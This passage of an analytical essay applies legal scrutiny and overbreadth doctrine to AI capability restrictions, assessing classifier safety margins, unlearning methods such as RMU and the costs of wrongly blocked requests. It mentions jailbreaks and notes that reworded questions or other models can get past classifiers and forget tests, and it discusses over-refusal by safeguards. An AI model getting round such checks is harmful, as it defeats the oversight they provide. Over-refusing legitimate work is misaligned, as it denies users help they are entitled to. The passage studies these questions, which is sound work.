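The list defines the actor less well. Until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users, it blocks high-risk work for professionals and criminals alike. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways to evade detection software, but says it blocks these techniques because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks. How common a technique is doesn't show how much the model would help attackers, since those who already use it may need no help. For each such technique, an assessor should ask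 for a comparison between the model's help and what existing tools provide.

### The safety margin and stacked precautions

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user who asks for a list of services running on a company's public servers might be maintaining them or choosing a target. Anthropic considers such scanning low-risk and would allow much of it, but any request that doesn't look very clearly safe triggers the classifier. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

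Courts are suspicious of extra precautions of this kind. In *Federal Election Comm'n v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a campaign use no more than $250,000 of donations received after the election to repay money the candidate had lent it. The government said the limit prevented corruption, but other laws already capped each donation at $2,900 per election and required disclosure of all but trivial ones. Those laws were themselves precautions, since few donations involve a corrupt bargain. The Court called the new limit "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis" and treated the added layer as a sign that the limit might be unnecessary. The government could not identify a single corrupt bargain involving repayment of such loans, although most states had no similar limit.

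A safety margin fits this description, because it widens one safeguard while access controls, safety training and later monitoring also operate. But safeguards against hackers fail in ways that donation caps don't. Stacking safeguards can be sensible engineering, because monitoring may still catch an attacker who learns to fool the classifier. The developer should report how many harmful requests the margin stops that the other safeguards would miss.

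Anthropic's earlier models, which had smaller margins, could serve as a comparison, as the states without a limit did in *Cruz*. If those margins let through little that led to harm, the case for a larger margin is weaker. The comparison is imperfect because a more capable model can do more damage with each request that gets through.

In *Brown*, the Court also denied that a government has "a compelling interest in each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal. That principle is a poor fit for rare and severe harms. If a wider margin raises the share of dangerous requests blocked from 98% to 99%, that one percentage point halves the number that get through. The assessor should therefore look at the requests that are still not blocked and at how much damage each could do.

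### A baseline that moves

Uplift depends on what else is available to an attacker, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), using Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as serious because the attacker would have gained something new. The same output from a present-day model would rate zero, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it.

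A purpose statement therefore needs a date and a list of comparison tools, and the assessor should repeat the comparison when a strong new model becomes available. A justified restriction may lose its purpose within months. Once other models can find the same flaws, a developer that stops its own model from finding them is mostly depriving defenders of help.

If rivals' models are the baseline, though, one company's release of a dangerous ability without safeguards lets every other company claim that its own model adds nothing, and each release can be used to justify the next. The assessor can reduce this problem by recording two figures: the uplift over what is available today, and the uplift that would remain if comparable developers adopted the same restriction. The second figure shows what a common rule could achieve.

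### How much danger a removal takes away

Once the baseline is fixed, the assessor can calculate how much uplift a restriction removes. Let *b* be the success rate at the target task with existing tools, *u* the rate with the unrestricted model, and *r* the rate with the restricted one. The following measure is a proposal, with no basis in case law:

share of uplift removed = (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *b*)

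If *u* is no higher than *b*, the model provides no uplift and the restriction fails at this step. If *r* falls below *b*, the share counts as 100%, since a wrongdoer would use the existing tools instead. The developer should measure *r* after a determined attempt to restore the ability, because further training can undo some removals.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a rare case with before-and-after figures. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without those cuts. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model,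 solved 85.7%.

How well the removal worked depends on the best model attackers already had. If that was K3, the unfiltered model would have added 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those, or about 17%. If attackers already had DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the unfiltered model would have added only 4.8 points, and the cuts removed all of them, because the released model scores lower than V4.1-Flash. This calculation uses test scores as a stand-in for what attackers can do. Total scores can also hide differences between tasks, so an attacker with both models could still benefit if Kimi solves some tasks that DeepSeek's model can't.

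Moonshot's purpose also needs a more exact baseline. Constantin describes the aim as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by that standard the cuts succeeded on this test. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, quotes the company as aiming not to extend the "absolute" frontier of cyber capability, which would include closed models that outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Moonshot says the released model is behind the best closed models, but if the unfiltered version was also behind them, the cuts were unnecessary for that aim.

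The drop from 90.5% to 81% shows that removing training data can lower a target capability. Measuring how much defensive skill disappeared with it would require a matching before-and-after comparison on legitimate security work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts probably affected only what the model learned after K3 and left in place whatever hacking knowledge K3 already contained.

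Tests of longer attacks suggest that much ability remained. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Moonshot model matched Anthropic's strong June 2026 model on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. The comparison doesn't include the unfiltered version, so it can't isolate the effect of the cuts, but it does show that a model can lose a tenth of its score on one hacking test and remain a capable attacker.

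### How long a restriction can help

If open models will soon provide the same ability, restricting a closed model only delays access to it. Estimates of the delay vary with the subject and the method. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on general benchmarks, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap appears to be longer for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months.

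Blocking an ability can be useful even if anyone can download it half a year later, because defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws. Attackers who get the ability afterwards will then face better-protected systems. The benefit depends on how fast defenders work and on whether they can use the restricted model in the meantime, since much of the delay is wasted if they can't.

These lags are averages across many tasks. An open model could trail by six months overall and still match closed models on the one ability a developer wants to remove, so an assessor needs to test that ability directly. The lag is most useful for deciding when to repeat the test. If a cyber restriction is justified by uplift over open models, the assessor should probably repeat the comparison within about four months, the short end of AISI's range.

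### A trial with laboratory novices

The best evidence on beginners in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on steps that virologists use to produce a virus from genetic material. Some participants could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. A purpose statement requires this comparison because it measures what AI adds to the tools an ordinary person already has.

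The researchers found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, with 5.2% succeeding with AI and 6.6% without it. At growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

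This is evidence against a large effect on beginners using the models of that time, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also provides no direct evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or about trained biologists, who might benefit more from advice because they can already do the manual work.

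Under strict scrutiny, ambiguous proof counts against whoever defends the restriction, as in *Brown*, so this trial could not justify removing all virology to stop novices. A classifier covering a few dangerous protocols could pass intermediate scrutiny if the developer had other substantial evidence for its forecast. For a current model, that evidence could come from a new trial with the same internet-only control group and more participants, including some who already have laboratory training.

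## Measuring the knowledge lost when a model is altered

The share of uplift removed shows how well a restriction fits its purpose, but narrow tailoring also limits what else the restriction may burden. To measure the burden of changing a model's weights or training data, an assessor must find out what legitimate knowledge the model has lost. The scores developers usually report measure this loss poorly.

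### Forget tests and retain tests

Researchers who study unlearning usually give the altered model two tests. A forget test covers the target capability, so a low score is a success. A retain test covers knowledge the model should keep, so its score should not change. If a developer removes weapons-related virology, the forget test might cover ways to make a virus more dangerous, while the retain test might cover subjects from algebra to world religions.

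The retain test is often MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers tend to report a single average. If a removal takes 30 points off virology and medical genetics each and leaves the other 55 subjects alone, the average falls by 2 × 30 / 57, or about 1.05 points, with every subject weighted equally. A removal that took one point off every subject would lower the average by nearly the same amount, but a virologist would hardly notice that loss and might have to stop using a model that had lost 30 points in virology.

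Any general test has this weakness because only a few of its subjects are close to a given target, and the model is most likely to lose knowledge in those subjects.

### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the field's standard test of whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions are a proxy because their writers left out anything too sensitive to publish. The paper also introduced an unlearning method now called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU (CUT in the paper's first version). RMU trains the model to shift its internal activity away from the usual pattern on hazardous text and to preserve that pattern on ordinary text.

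The table gives scores for the first version of the method on two open models, in per cent. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Relation to the target | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Target | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Virology | Close neighbour | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College biology | Same field | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Target | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
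| Computer security | Close neighbour | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | Same field | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | Overall score | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Zephyr's overall score fell by only 1.5 points, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. Yi lost 38 points in computer security, more than twice what it lost on the cybersecurity target. Part of that difference comes from the guessing floor, since Yi had only 20.8 points to lose on the target before reaching 25%. A fairer measure is the share of the above-chance score that disappears:

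share of knowledge lost = (before − after) / (before − chance)

By this measure, Yi lost 80% of the targeted cybersecurity knowledge, 64% of its knowledge of computer security and 36% of its knowledge of college computer science, but only 8% of the knowledge tested by MMLU as a whole.

The researchers reported this damage themselves and said the method "unlearns too much". Later summaries can omit it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as able to lower WMDP biology scores without greatly reducing MMLU scores, which is accurate but leaves out virology.

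Some of the damage may come from the choice of ordinary text. The researchers had collected general biology papers for the model to keep, but they used Wikipedia articles instead, so nothing in the training specifically protected virology. They switched because the method worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the target text, and text close to the target risked teaching the model what it had just lost.

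The researchers also tried removing school and university subjects. Removing physics lowered the model's mathematics score by about one point, while removing international and professional law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%. They left WMDP's chemistry in place because they were unsure that removing it would be worth the loss of general abilities, and so applied the balancing step of *Oakes* before doing any damage.

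### Knowledge holes

A test with fixed subjects can find losses only in those subjects. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, wrote new questions to look for gaps elsewhere. They define a knowledge hole as a question that meets four conditions:

- The question is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The altered model answers it badly.
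- The text that the model was supposed to forget does not contain the answer.

To check for lost knowledge near the target, the researchers had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forgotten text. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless reply. RMU lowered the MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but 45.7% of the answers to these questions got a 1, compared with none before the removal. The researchers used another method, NPOGD, on a different set of harmful text. MMLU rose by 0.1 points, but 31.7% of the answers to questions near that target got a 1.

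Ko and colleagues also trained a model to find questions that the altered model would fail, rewarding it for each one it found. On the resulting set, 98.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest grade. Because the researchers kept only questions that had already produced failures, this result shows that a search can find such failures, not how often ordinary users would see them. The researchers wrote the neighbouring questions without looking at how the altered model performed, so those questions give a better idea of how common failures are near the target, although there were only 105 of them for RMU.

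Those 105 questions probably also miss some losses. RMU was used to make the model forget a set of biology papers with plenty of harmless content, and the fourth condition excluded any question that could be answered from those papers. A developer that wants to remove only a dangerous ability should count the harmless facts in them as neighbouring knowledge.

The holes were difficult to repair. For a method called LLMU, one repair restored the neighbouring answers to nearly their original quality, but it also made 90% of the model's responses to the harmful prompts harmful again. Another repair brought back only 10% of the harmful responses, but a new search then found more questions, and 65.5% of the model's answers to them got the lowest grade. A developer that patches known holes should therefore test the model on newly written questions before claiming to have restored the lost knowledge.

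### How damage spreads from the target

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, separate three kinds of damage: intended damage to the forgotten text, damage to other text on the same topic, and damage to text on unrelated topics. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten topics, and used three methods to remove each set from two open models. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word.

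Gradient ascent, the crudest method, trains a model to do badly on the text it is meant to forget. On a Llama model, it raised perplexity 5.2-fold on that text, 3.8-fold on the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Higher perplexity doesn't prove a model has lost knowledge, so the researchers also gave these models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the text to be forgotten, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on unrelated topics. The loss on unrelated topics was nearly a third of the intended loss, and it could affect many more users.

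The other two methods did much less damage, but they also removed less of the target. To compare methods fairly, Su and colleagues divide the damage to other text by the damage to the forgotten text:

collateral damage ratio = log(perplexity increase on other text) / log(perplexity increase on forgotten text)

Each increase is the perplexity after removal divided by the perplexity before. A ratio near 0 means the removal was selective, and a ratio of 1 means it raised perplexity on the other text as much as on the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average increases give ratios of roughly 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on unrelated topics.

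The researchers then tried to predict this ratio before removing anything, using features such as the length of the texts and how close the two sets were in meaning. The best of three predictors explained 58% to 89% of the variation on a topic left out of its training, depending on the model and method. It is less clear how well the predictors rank removals by risk. For the UNDIAL method, the paper reports rank correlations of at least 0.86 on both models, but only 0.59 for Llama in a control experiment that it describes as using the same validation.

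Even a rough forecast could help an assessor. If a developer could have known that one choice of text would do much more damage than another, it can't call the extra damage unavoidable.

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) plots the accuracy a model loses against distance from the knowledge targeted for removal. The benchmark starts from 584 topics behind WMDP's biology questions, ranks Wikipedia articles by how close they are in meaning to each topic, and includes about 353,000 questions generated from those articles. All eight unlearning methods tested on a Llama model did the most damage near the target, with less damage to more distant topics. With a method called ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while two others, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had scored the same methods on MMLU and found little general harm.

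Rinberg and colleagues distinguish unavoidable damage from incidental damage. Unavoidable damage occurs because a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so fully removing the ability means removing those pieces too. Incidental damage occurs when two subjects just appear together in the training text. All eight methods started from the same model and had the same target, so entanglement alone can't explain why their curves differ. If two methods remove the target equally thoroughly but one does more harm elsewhere, the extra harm was avoidable.

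The same study found that models did much better on questions closely related to WMDP's than on WMDP's own questions, even when both covered the same topic. A developer could therefore report a low score on a forget test such as WMDP for a model that still answers when someone words the question differently.

### A method designed for dual-use concepts

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* tries to protect neighbouring knowledge from the start. The method uses harmless questions on the same subjects as harmful ones, such as how to check a software patch rather than how to exploit the flaw it fixes. It records the model's internal activity on the harmless questions, finds the main directions in that activity, and blocks any change to the edited weights that would act along them. The directions found in the sample questions accounted for 95% of the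 activity in the main experiments. The guarantee covers only those directions, so other harmless answers can still change.

On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the better of the method's two versions cut compliance with harmful questions from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all 519 harmless test questions. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The method mainly made the model refuse more often and removed little of its knowledge.

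The result for harmless questions also needs care, because it measures whether the model answers, not whether it answers correctly, and so can miss a loss of knowledge. Altered with the same method, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions. But its cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 52.4% to 32.3%, a loss of about 73% of its margin above chance.

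### What multiple-choice tests miss

Ko and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much knowledge survives, because choosing the right option from four is easier than explaining something. Their RMU model scored almost as well as the original on MMLU, but it couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

Written answers can mislead in the other direction, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer, as Qwen's results suggest. The assessor should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. Language models that grade written answers can also be biased. Kale and Harris (2026) note in *ConceptGuard* that their grader might favour the style of their harmless examples, because a model from the same family wrote them.

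Multiple-choice tests also can't show much loss in a subject that the model barely knew. Zephyr scored only 38.8% in physics before any removal, so its score could fall only about 14 points before reaching chance. The WMDP paper also says that many of its biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model could have memorised the facts without being able to use them in a real project.

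Multiple-choice questions can still cover many subjects with little effort. For subjects near the target, the assessor should add written answers and practical tasks set by people who work in those fields. A vaccine maker could ask the original and altered models why a batch of cells is producing too little virus, and experts could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Choosing the comparison model

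Any measure of loss depends on which model the assessor compares with the altered one, and the choice can change the result greatly. The obvious choice is the original model. The strict definition of unlearning instead implies a comparison with a model retrained without the target data, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also treats as the ideal.

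Let *O* be the original model's score on a neighbouring subject, *R* the retrained model's score and *A* the altered model's score. Then:

*O* − *A* = (*O* − *R*) + (*R* − *A*)

*O* − *R* is the loss from never having seen the target data, and *R* − *A* is any further loss caused by the unlearning method. Suppose the original model (*O*) scores 70 in virology, the retrained model (*R*) 52 and the altered model (*A*) 50. A developer that uses the retrained model as its baseline can truthfully report a loss of two points, although virologists now have a model that scores 20 points lower than the original.

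The problem is worse when a developer filters training data, because the altered model is the model trained without the removed data. *R* and *A* are therefore the same, and the reported loss is zero even if the filter removed half of the biology in the training data.

Comparison with a retrained model can also show that an unlearning method did worse than it needed to. Kale and Harris trained models on 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless answers about the same concepts, then tried to remove the harmful ones. On a Llama model, harmless answers scored 0.59 for helpfulness before the removal and 0.52 after RMU, a loss of 0.07. A model trained only on the harmless answers scored 0.67, so the loss measured against that model was 0.15. RMU also separated helpful from harmful behaviour only half as well as the clean training did, scoring 0.31 against 0.62. The researchers could remove every harmful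 answer from the clean model's training data and keep every harmless one, which a real filter can rarely do.

The assessor should measure collateral loss against the original model, because that is the model users had before the restriction. A model retrained without the target data helps explain why the loss occurred. If retraining a large model costs too much, a developer could train two small models, one with the target data and one without, though the results might not carry over to the large model.

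### A loss profile in place of one score

A loss profile shows how much knowledge a model has lost at several distances from the knowledge targeted for removal. The profile is proposed by analogy with narrow tailoring, and no court or regulator requires it. Before seeing any results, the assessor sorts test questions into four bands by their distance from the target, then reports the average loss and the worst-hit subject in each band. The invented figures below show the points lost compared with the original model.

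| Band | Retrained model | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Close neighbours, such as general virology | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| The rest of the field, such as other biology | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Unrelated subjects | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both removals take away the same amount of the target, so the assessor can compare them directly. They also do equal damage to general virology, and most of that damage appears in the retrained model too, which suggests that general virology is entangled with the target. Removal B lowers scores by another 9 points in the rest of biology and 6 in unrelated subjects, although Removal A shows that neither loss is necessary. A developer that chose Removal B would have trouble passing even intermediate scrutiny, because the removal burdens much more legitimate capability than necessary.

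Removal A does not pass automatically. The method may be justified because harmful and legitimate knowledge are entangled, but the developer still has to show that the benefit of preventing the harm outweighs the 20-point loss in virology.

The retrained model also depends on which data the developer excluded. If the developer labels all of virology as target data, the retrained model will contain little knowledge of virology, and the loss will look unavoidable. The assessor should check the excluded data against the purpose statement and ask for a second comparison with a model retrained after excluding less data. A different training method that separated target knowledge from legitimate knowledge from the start might also reduce the loss.

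Sorting questions by subject can still miss damage. Li and colleagues found that removing a model's knowledge of some people, brands or other named things also damaged its knowledge of others that seemed unrelated, because the model stored them in overlapping ways. The profile should therefore include a random sample of distant subjects and a search for failures, like the one Ko and colleagues ran. The assessor should report the search results separately, since adding them to the averages would make failures look more common than they are.

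## Weighing blocked legitimate requests against blocked harmful ones

A classifier that screens requests leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a loss profile would show no damage. The classifier instead burdens people whose legitimate requests it blocks. An assessor can compare the number of these requests with the number of harmful ones it stops. American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether a law is overbroad.

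### How courts compare proper and improper applications

In *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that barred state employees from most party politics. Three employees had allegedly pressed colleagues to help re-elect their boss. They accepted that Oklahoma could punish this, but argued that the whole law was invalid because it also covered political buttons and bumper stickers. The Court held that overbreadth must be substantial when "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep", and that courts could deal with any improper ban on buttons case by case.

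In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court described the comparison between a law's improper and proper applications as a ratio. Helaman Hansen had sold more than 450 noncitizens a worthless route to citizenship through "adult adoption", and a jury convicted him under a law against encouraging illegal immigration. He argued that the law would also punish a minister who welcomed undocumented people into a congregation. The Court read the law as covering only deliberate solicitation or help with specific illegal acts. Hansen could not name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years, so the Court found no "lopsided ratio" of improper to proper applications and upheld the law.

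Justice Thomas agreed with the result but criticized the doctrine, partly because it lets judges strike down laws by adding up hypothetical violations. This objection applies less to a count of AI requests, because a developer's logs record what users actually asked.

The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) that a court must consider a law's full range of applications and may strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Florida and Texas had limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts, and the lower courts had looked mainly at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out how the laws affected direct messages, email filters or payment apps. EPIC's *Far From a Punt*, a commentary from a privacy organisation, calls this test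 "a dizzying burden" for challengers.

Applying the rule in *Moody* to a classifier means sampling from all its traffic. A critic who tests only virology questions will overstate the excess, and a developer who tests only everyday conversation will understate it. Outside critics can't see the traffic, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer at the two higher levels of scrutiny. None of the three opinions sets a threshold for the ratio of legitimate to harmful requests blocked.

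### More than a million innocent websites

A count of this kind helped defeat a 2002 Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block child sexual abuse material. As the federal judge DuBois (2004) described in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, the state attorney general's office sent providers notices naming illegal pages, and providers often responded by blocking the page's IP address, which thousands of unrelated sites could share. One notice cut off the website of a rural community centre, whose webmaster, Laura Blain, spent days looking for the fault. At least 15,574 other sites shared its address.

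The judge found that providers had blocked more than 1,190,000 innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones, a ratio of at least 2,975 to 1. The count of illegal sites appears to cover the state's whole campaign, while the count of innocent sites comes from about a dozen notices that an expert traced and leaves out some 500,000 more sites at the Spanish host Terra.es. The true ratio was therefore probably higher, although both sides agreed that the expert's database was only a rough approximation. Three blocked addresses account for all but about 21,000 of the innocent sites.

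Despite these numbers, DuBois rejected the overbreadth claim. The text of the law covered only illegal material, and it had not deterred anyone from speaking, since most owners of blocked sites didn't know about the blocks. The law instead failed intermediate scrutiny because it suppressed far more protected speech than necessary and the state had no evidence that it had reduced child abuse. The judge also found its procedures inadequate. The case is therefore an example of counting blocked sites under narrow tailoring, and it sets no numerical limit for overbreadth.

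Pennsylvania argued that the providers were to blame for choosing crude methods. The judge disagreed, because the providers had chosen reasonably among the methods they had. A court could apply the same reasoning to a government order that AI developers stop their models from discussing a type of attack. If the only practical filters are crude, the legitimate requests they block should count against the order.

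### Calculating the ratio

The calculations that follow are a proposal by analogy with these cases, and no court uses them. All inputs are illustrative unless a source is named. Let *p* be the share of all requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Then:

legitimate requests blocked per harmful request blocked = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp*)

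Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, so 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are legitimate. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests (*t*) and 0.1% of legitimate ones (*f*) stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. It blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so fewer than 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds small because it is the share of all legitimate requests that are blocked. The overbreadth test instead compares the number of blocked legitimate requests with the number of harmful requests the restriction properly blocks, which here is only 95.

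When a danger is rare, almost any filter looks bad by this measure. A classifier with a false-positive rate a hundred times lower would still block about 100 legitimate requests to stop 95 harmful ones. It would fail on a bare count even if each of those 95 requests could have led to a death, so the assessor also has to consider how much harm each block does and how much it prevents.

An assessor can estimate the ratio without knowing *p* by having reviewers sort a random sample of blocked requests into legitimate and harmful. The sample has to be large, since 1,000 blocked requests in this example would include only about nine harmful ones. Reviewers will find some dual-use requests whose purpose they can't determine. The assessor can calculate the ratio twice, counting those requests first as legitimate and then as harmful, and report both results.

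### The break-even figure

Suppose each wrongly blocked request costs the user $5 in lost time or work. Stopping one harmful request then costs about 105 × $5, or $526. The classifier breaks even if each harmful request it stops averts $526 of expected harm, which is the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance that answering the request would have caused it. In general, with *c* as the cost of a wrongful block:

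break-even harm per request stopped = *c* × *f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp*)

The result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| Harmful share of requests | Legitimate blocked per harmful blocked | Break-even harm per request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.05 | $5.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5 | $53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 105 | $526 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,053 | $5,263 |

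Having a less capable model answer blocked requests lowers the cost of wrongful blocks. If its answer preserves 80% of the request's value to the user, each wrongful block costs $1 and the break-even figure falls to about $105. This assumes the weaker model gives a wrongdoer nothing useful. If it supplies half of the dangerous help, each block averts only half of the harm, and the expected harm from the original request would have to be about $211 to justify the classifier.

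Counting blocked harmful requests can also overstate the benefit. In Pennsylvania, anyone could get around the blocks by using an anonymous proxy service or, in many cases, another internet provider. Suppose 60% of the wrongdoers a classifier stops still get the same help by rewording the request or using a different model. Only 38 of the 95 blocks then prevent anything, and the break-even figure without fallback rises from $526 to $1,316. Legitimate users can reword their requests too, so the assessor should account for this when estimating the cost of a wrongful block.

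### What a wider filter adds

In a 2002 ruling on library internet filters, the federal District Court for eastern Pennsylvania called the trade-off between blocking too much and too little "inherent". The Supreme Court later reversed the ruling. Suppose the developer in the example widens its filter, which now catches 97% of harmful requests and blocks 0.3% of legitimate ones.

| | Original filter | Wider filter | Added by widening |
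|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Legitimate blocked per harmful blocked | 105 | 309 | 10,000 |
| Break-even harm at $5 per wrongful block | $526 | $1,546 | $50,000 |

Widening the filter blocks 20,000 more legitimate requests to stop two more harmful ones, so each of those two must avert $50,000 of expected harm to justify the change. The average for the wider filter is only $1,546 per blocked harmful request because it includes the 95 that the narrower filter already blocked at a much lower cost. A safety margin is a widening of this kind, so a developer that defends one should report the effect of the last widening as well as the average.

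The widening also reduces the number of harmful requests that get through from five to three, which may justify blocking more legitimate ones if the danger is severe.

Blocking slightly more harmful requests can mean blocking many more legitimate ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins, and sometimes refused to engage with a sequence. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the benign ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. If 1 in 1,000 sequences were a toxin, Opus would refuse about 86 benign sequences for each toxin it refused, and Sonnet about 454. Moving from Opus's refusal rates to Sonnet's would mean refusing about 4,800 more benign sequences for each additional toxin refused.

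This comparison is between two models, not two settings of one filter, so it is only a rough guide to how many more legitimate requests a wider filter would block. Sonnet's apparent advantage in toxin refusals may be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the difference on benign sequences is far too large for that. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, engaged with every sequence, including the toxins, so its false-positive rate by this measure was zero. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the catch rate.

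### Rare catastrophes

Critics of this arithmetic could say that counting requests ignores what matters most, the severity of the harm. Nearly all harmful requests might have no effect, while one leads to an epidemic that kills millions. A method that prices a wrongful block at $5 seems badly suited to such a risk.

The break-even figure can include a catastrophe, but the assessor has to state how likely it is. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The original filter is worthwhile if at least 1 in 1.9 billion of the harmful requests it stops would have led to that outbreak. The widening is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 1 in 20 million. People can argue about whether the chance is that high, but they can't check a defender's assertion that no risk of a pandemic is acceptable.

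A stronger version of the objection is that nobody can estimate such probabilities, so the result of the calculation is also a guess. This is partly true, but a decision may not need an exact estimate. If informed estimates ran from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, the expected harm from each harmful request would be between $1,000 and $10,000. At both ends of that range, the original filter would pass and the widening would fail.

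An assessor who counts rare catastrophes from harmful requests should also count rare losses from blocking legitimate ones, because some of the blocked users may be working to prevent an outbreak. If one wrongful block in a billion delayed research that would have prevented a $1 trillion epidemic, the average cost of a wrongful block would rise by $1,000, and the original filter's break-even figure would rise from $526 to about $106,000. *Hansen* requires a challenger's examples to be realistic, and the same standard should apply to both feared attacks and lost cures.

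Some people would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster. The assessor can allow for this by multiplying the harm by a stated factor.

### What published error rates measure

Developers and researchers publish false-positive rates that look comparable but measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on classifiers that defend a model against jailbreaks, reports that they blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder, graduate-level questions. The paper also says that the classifiers did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic. These results are consistent because most users never ask advanced chemistry questions.

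Exam questions differ from working chemists' requests, so the higher figure doesn't mean that chemists would lose a quarter of their work. But it shows that a rate averaged over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on people whose questions are close to the target. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, and the researchers attribute the high rate mainly to the classifiers' limited ability.

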